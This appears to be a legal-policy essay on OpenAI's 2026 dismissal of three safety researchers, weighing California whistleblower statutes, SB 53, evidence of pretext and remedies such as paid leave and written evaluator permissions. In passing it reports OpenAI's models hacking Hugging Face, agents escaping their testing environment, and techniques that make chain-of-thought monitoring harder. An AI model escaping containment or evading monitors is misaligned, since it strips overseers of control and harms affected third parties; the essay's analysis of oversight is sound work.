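None of these proposals was law when OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026, so the three would have to rely mainly on California's statutes. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this and believe they lost their jobs over safety work that required them to talk to people outside the company.

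### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company asked METR, an evaluation organisation, to investigate independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Balesni worked on the company's own investigation of the attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and a second group, Redwood Research, access for six days, and that critics thought METR had too little time and access.

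On 1 September the news site The Information published a story, based on leaked information, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The concern was that models built this way would be harder to monitor. Safety researchers try to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and they can catch less if they can't read as much of that reasoning.

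OpenAI publicly welcomed outside scrutiny in the weeks before it dismissed the researchers. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". About two weeks later its president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after the signing, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for whistleblowers.

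*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz (2026) summarises the *Journal*'s report that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

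OpenAI replied on X the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members cannot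 compel a company to reply.

### What each side says

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited the handling of information. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. The reasons in this table therefore come only from the researchers.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's reply |
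|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him this reason orally, not in writing. Wang gives the most detailed account. She says the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Her inbox then mixed the executive's messages with her own, without showing whom each was for.

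Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking the story to The Information, and say the leak damaged their own work on an agreement between companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. They mention a rumour that they shared a memo written for the board, and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

According to Constantin, the three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. But they accept that Balesni shared some material after editing it, so the dispute may be about whether he removed enough. News reports disagree about what the information was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs. A researcher could warn an evaluator that new models are becoming harder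 to monitor without revealing the infrastructure's architecture or the models' designs.

OpenAI could have a strong case and still withhold the details, because publishing them could reveal the information it wants to protect and expose it to a defamation suit. It also has reason to worry about spying, since in a separate case that October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But OpenAI has publicly accused the three researchers of breaking "clear policies" without naming the policies, which makes the accusation almost impossible to answer. A judge could assess the accusation by reading the evidence in private, without OpenAI having to publish it.

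### Whether the law protects contact with an evaluator

The recipients listed in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code do not include private evaluators, even those the company invited in. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. He wrote this before the three researchers published their account, and he reserved judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

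If a court believed everything Korbak says about his dismissal, it would find that OpenAI dismissed him for how he talked to METR. The statute does not protect talking to METR, so the dismissal could be unfair but still lawful.

The three would therefore need another basis for protection, and the strongest is probably what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. If he or the others also told a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of law, that report could be a protected disclosure. The case would then depend on whether the report contributed to the dismissal, and the contact with METR would matter mainly as OpenAI's competing explanation.

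California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, might protect the three researchers. It also covers employees whose employer punishes them because it believes they may report a breach of law to a government agency. California's Attorney General sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the same week that news of the dismissals broke. The timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI dismissed them for this reason, but an internal message showing that managers feared what the three might tell the state would be strong evidence.

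The researchers could also argue that the dismissals violated public policy, relying on an exception that judges have made to at-will employment. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the state sees some value in such assessments. OpenAI would reply that the legislature considered protecting outside evaluators and removed them from the bill. That reply is strong, because a court would be reluctant to use public policy to restore a protection that legislators had removed.

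Evidence that managers approved the contact would help the researchers, though it would not make the contact a protected disclosure. If OpenAI told Korbak to talk to METR, it would find it harder to show that it dismissed him for doing so.

### What a judge would need for a temporary order

An employee can seek a temporary order under section 1107.1 only after starting a lawsuit or an administrative case. No lawsuit or retaliation complaint by any of the three was public by early December 2026, although a complaint to a state agency might not be made public. If they had petitioned five days after a dismissal on 1 October, and a judge had taken four weeks as in the engineer's example, they could have had an order by about 3 November.

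The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, concerns the Hugging Face attack rather than the dismissals, and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. If the state proves this, it will show that OpenAI needed people who would raise concerns about monitoring, but not why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

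To get an order, the researchers would first have to show that they were covered employees. Korbak and Balesni should be able to show this easily, because both worked on monitoring models and SB 53 counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident. Wang probably qualifies too, because she co-led the programme that produced OpenAI's safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe.

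They would then need to identify a protected report, which is the main thing missing from what they have published. Their letter describes open debate about safety but does not mention a specific warning that a manager received and resented. A general concern that models are becoming harder to monitor might not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A report that OpenAI had skipped a test required by its own safety framework would be much easier to use.

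According to Constantin, the House Democrats' letter describes the kind of warning that could help. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The article does not name the two employees, so it gives no reason to assume that either was among the three dismissed researchers.

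Finally, the judge would need some evidence that the people who decided on the dismissals knew about the report and were influenced by it. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would help if one of the researchers had reported a legal violation on or after 3 July. A temporary order requires only reasonable cause, so an email in which a manager complained about the report might well be enough, even if OpenAI had evidence of a breach that could win the case at trial.

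The judge must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Her opinion carries limited weight because she is a party to the dispute. Testimony from current employees who had stopped talking to evaluators or reporting problems would be better evidence. But this factor matters only once the researchers have shown reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI retaliated.

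### Telling a breach from a pretext

The next table lists evidence that would help a court decide whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

| Evidence | Suggests a genuine breach | Suggests a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | It clearly banned the conduct at the time | OpenAI wrote or reinterpreted it afterwards |
| The start of the investigation | A leak or security alert prompted it | A safety objection prompted it |
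| The material shared | It included secrets the evaluator did not need | Managers had approved it, or it contained no secrets |
| Other employees | OpenAI dismissed people for the same conduct | OpenAI tolerated the same conduct in others |
| Wang's email records | She opened many messages | She opened one and reported it at once |

The two sides disagree most directly about the policy. OpenAI calls its rules "clear", but Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing policies for it "in real time". The documents should show who is right. Korbak's position would be weak if OpenAI had told staff in August to use only company channels with METR, and OpenAI's would be weak if the first written rule dates from late September.

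How the investigation began may be even more revealing. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look for a leaker after 1 September. It could have questioned everyone who knew about the new technique, found the Signal chats by accident, and acted on them in good faith even though the three researchers had nothing to do with the leak. Or a manager tired of their objections could have used the leak as an excuse to search their phones. The chats would turn up either way, so a court would have to look at whom OpenAI investigated first and why.

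Disappearing messages leave both sides with less evidence. Many people use them to protect secrets, because someone who later steals a phone finds nothing to read, so the setting alone does not show that the messages contained anything confidential. Still, OpenAI has valuable secrets and can reasonably complain that it cannot check what its employees shared. If the researchers proved that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and missing messages would make that harder. Greenblatt's copies may be gone too, although OpenAI's logs could show which files the researchers opened or copied.

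A court would also compare the reasons OpenAI gave in private with the ones it gave in public, because an employer whose explanation changes is less credible. OpenAI's public statements concern sensitive information. If it told Balesni that he spoke too much to safety organisations, that sounds like an objection to the contact itself. The two explanations could still be compatible if OpenAI meant that he had revealed too much.

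The three cases may have different answers. An accidental click on an email has little in common with private messages to an outside researcher. OpenAI would need to explain why both justified dismissal at about the same time. One possible explanation is that a single investigation uncovered both. Wang's account is much easier to check than the others, since her request to the IT department, the email logs and her message to the executive should all be dated.

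### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, but she too disputes the reason given for her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues, who write as advocates for whistleblowers, add that she had raised concerns about child safety.

Her objection was apparently internal, so it probably reached someone the law recognises as a recipient. But a product's danger to individual children would probably not meet SB 53's threshold, because the harm would not come from a single catastrophic incident. She would probably have to show that she had reported a breach of some other law. The researchers' concerns about losing control of models are closer to what SB 53 covers, but some of the people they spoke to are not on its list of recipients.

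The evidence of pretext would differ as well. OpenAI's reason for dismissing the executive did not involve information, so nobody would need to examine technical secrets. A court could ask whether the male employee complained before she objected to the launch, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints. A documented complaint from before her objection would help OpenAI considerably, but it would help her if managers went looking for complaints only after she objected.

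Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had earlier clashed with the company, also over sharing a document. He wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection against espionage, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. According to his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending it. He also says that before OpenAI dismissed him, interviewers asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. Wang may have had such cases in mind when she wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

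These accounts give a court a reason to ask for OpenAI's records of earlier dismissals, which could show whether the company treated critics more harshly than other staff who broke the same rules. The accounts come mostly from former employees and their supporters, and three disputes at a large company do not prove a policy of retaliation.

### An independent investigator

OpenAI says its investigation was thorough, but OpenAI chose what to investigate and decided what the findings meant. An independent investigator bound by confidentiality could answer a few narrow questions: what prompted the search, what the three researchers shared, whether anyone had allowed it, and what happened to others who did the same. The investigator could publish the answers without the technical detail.

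An employer could object that this would show its secrets to another outsider, that a suspected leaker would remain on the staff during the inquiry, and that managers should judge whom to trust. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by ABC News that its work requires "a high degree of trust". These objections justify strict confidentiality and a short deadline, but not letting the company be the only judge of its own motives. If the investigator only reported facts, management would still make the decision about trust.

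Employees would have a different objection if the company picked and paid the investigator. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, and that committee, rather than the managers who dismissed them, could appoint the investigator. A better arrangement would let each side reject a candidate. House Democrats could also press for answers once they take control in January 2027 and their committees can issue subpoenas. But a congressional inquiry is likely to be slower and more political than a private one, and less able to keep technical details secret.

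### Paid leave without access

OpenAI could have cut off the three researchers' access to its systems and kept paying them while someone independent checked the company's findings. Three months of paid leave for all three would have cost about $418,000, assuming each earned $557,000 a year, the median pay that Anthropic's engineers report. That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, and ending their access would have provided most of the security benefit of dismissal.

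OpenAI's best objection to paid leave is that it had already finished investigating. The engineer was dismissed long before the company knew what had happened to the safety test, but OpenAI says it dismissed these three researchers only after establishing a breach. If that is true, leave would mean paying people for months after they had broken the rules, while their equity continued to vest. Other employees might conclude that anyone who works with an evaluator is safe from dismissal.

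A judge can limit that problem by ordering leave only where there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, and by ending the leave if an independent inquiry confirms the breach. Even with Korbak on paid leave, METR would lose its technical contact at OpenAI, and colleagues who saw him leave the building with a security guard might be just as frightened. The company should therefore have to name a replacement and tell staff that contact with evaluators is still allowed.

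### Written permission for contact with evaluators

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A written permission could name the evaluator's staff, the subjects they may discuss, the documents they may see and the channel they must use. It could cover test results and descriptions of a danger but exclude model designs. If OpenAI had given Korbak such a document, a judge could compare it with what he did and might quickly settle much of the dispute.

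An employer could object that nobody can list every permitted subject in advance, especially in an emergency like the Hugging Face investigation. Waiting for approval could slow the evaluator down when speed matters most. The permission could name a manager who must answer new requests within a day, and protect employees who act on a recorded oral approval until written approval arrives.

The company also has good reason to require a channel that keeps messages. Researchers may hesitate to speak frankly if their managers can read everything, so the evaluator could hold the archive and release it only to an investigator or a court. The permission should apply to the evaluator as an organisation, not to a friend who works there. Greenblatt was at Redwood during the Signal chats but has since left, and Redwood can't take back anything he learned about OpenAI.

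Written permission would not help an employee who believes the company is misleading the evaluator, because the company would be unlikely to approve that conversation. Under current California law, that employee could go to the Attorney General, who may lack the expertise to judge the claim. Legislators could also protect disclosures to an evaluator that the developer has already engaged to examine the system and that has agreed to keep secrets. The law would then protect an employee who corrected a false statement to METR, but not one who sent the same files to an unapproved researcher. Bullock's scepticism is reasonable for outside groups in general, since any organisation can call itself a safety group, but it is less persuasive for an evaluator that the developer has chosen to let in.
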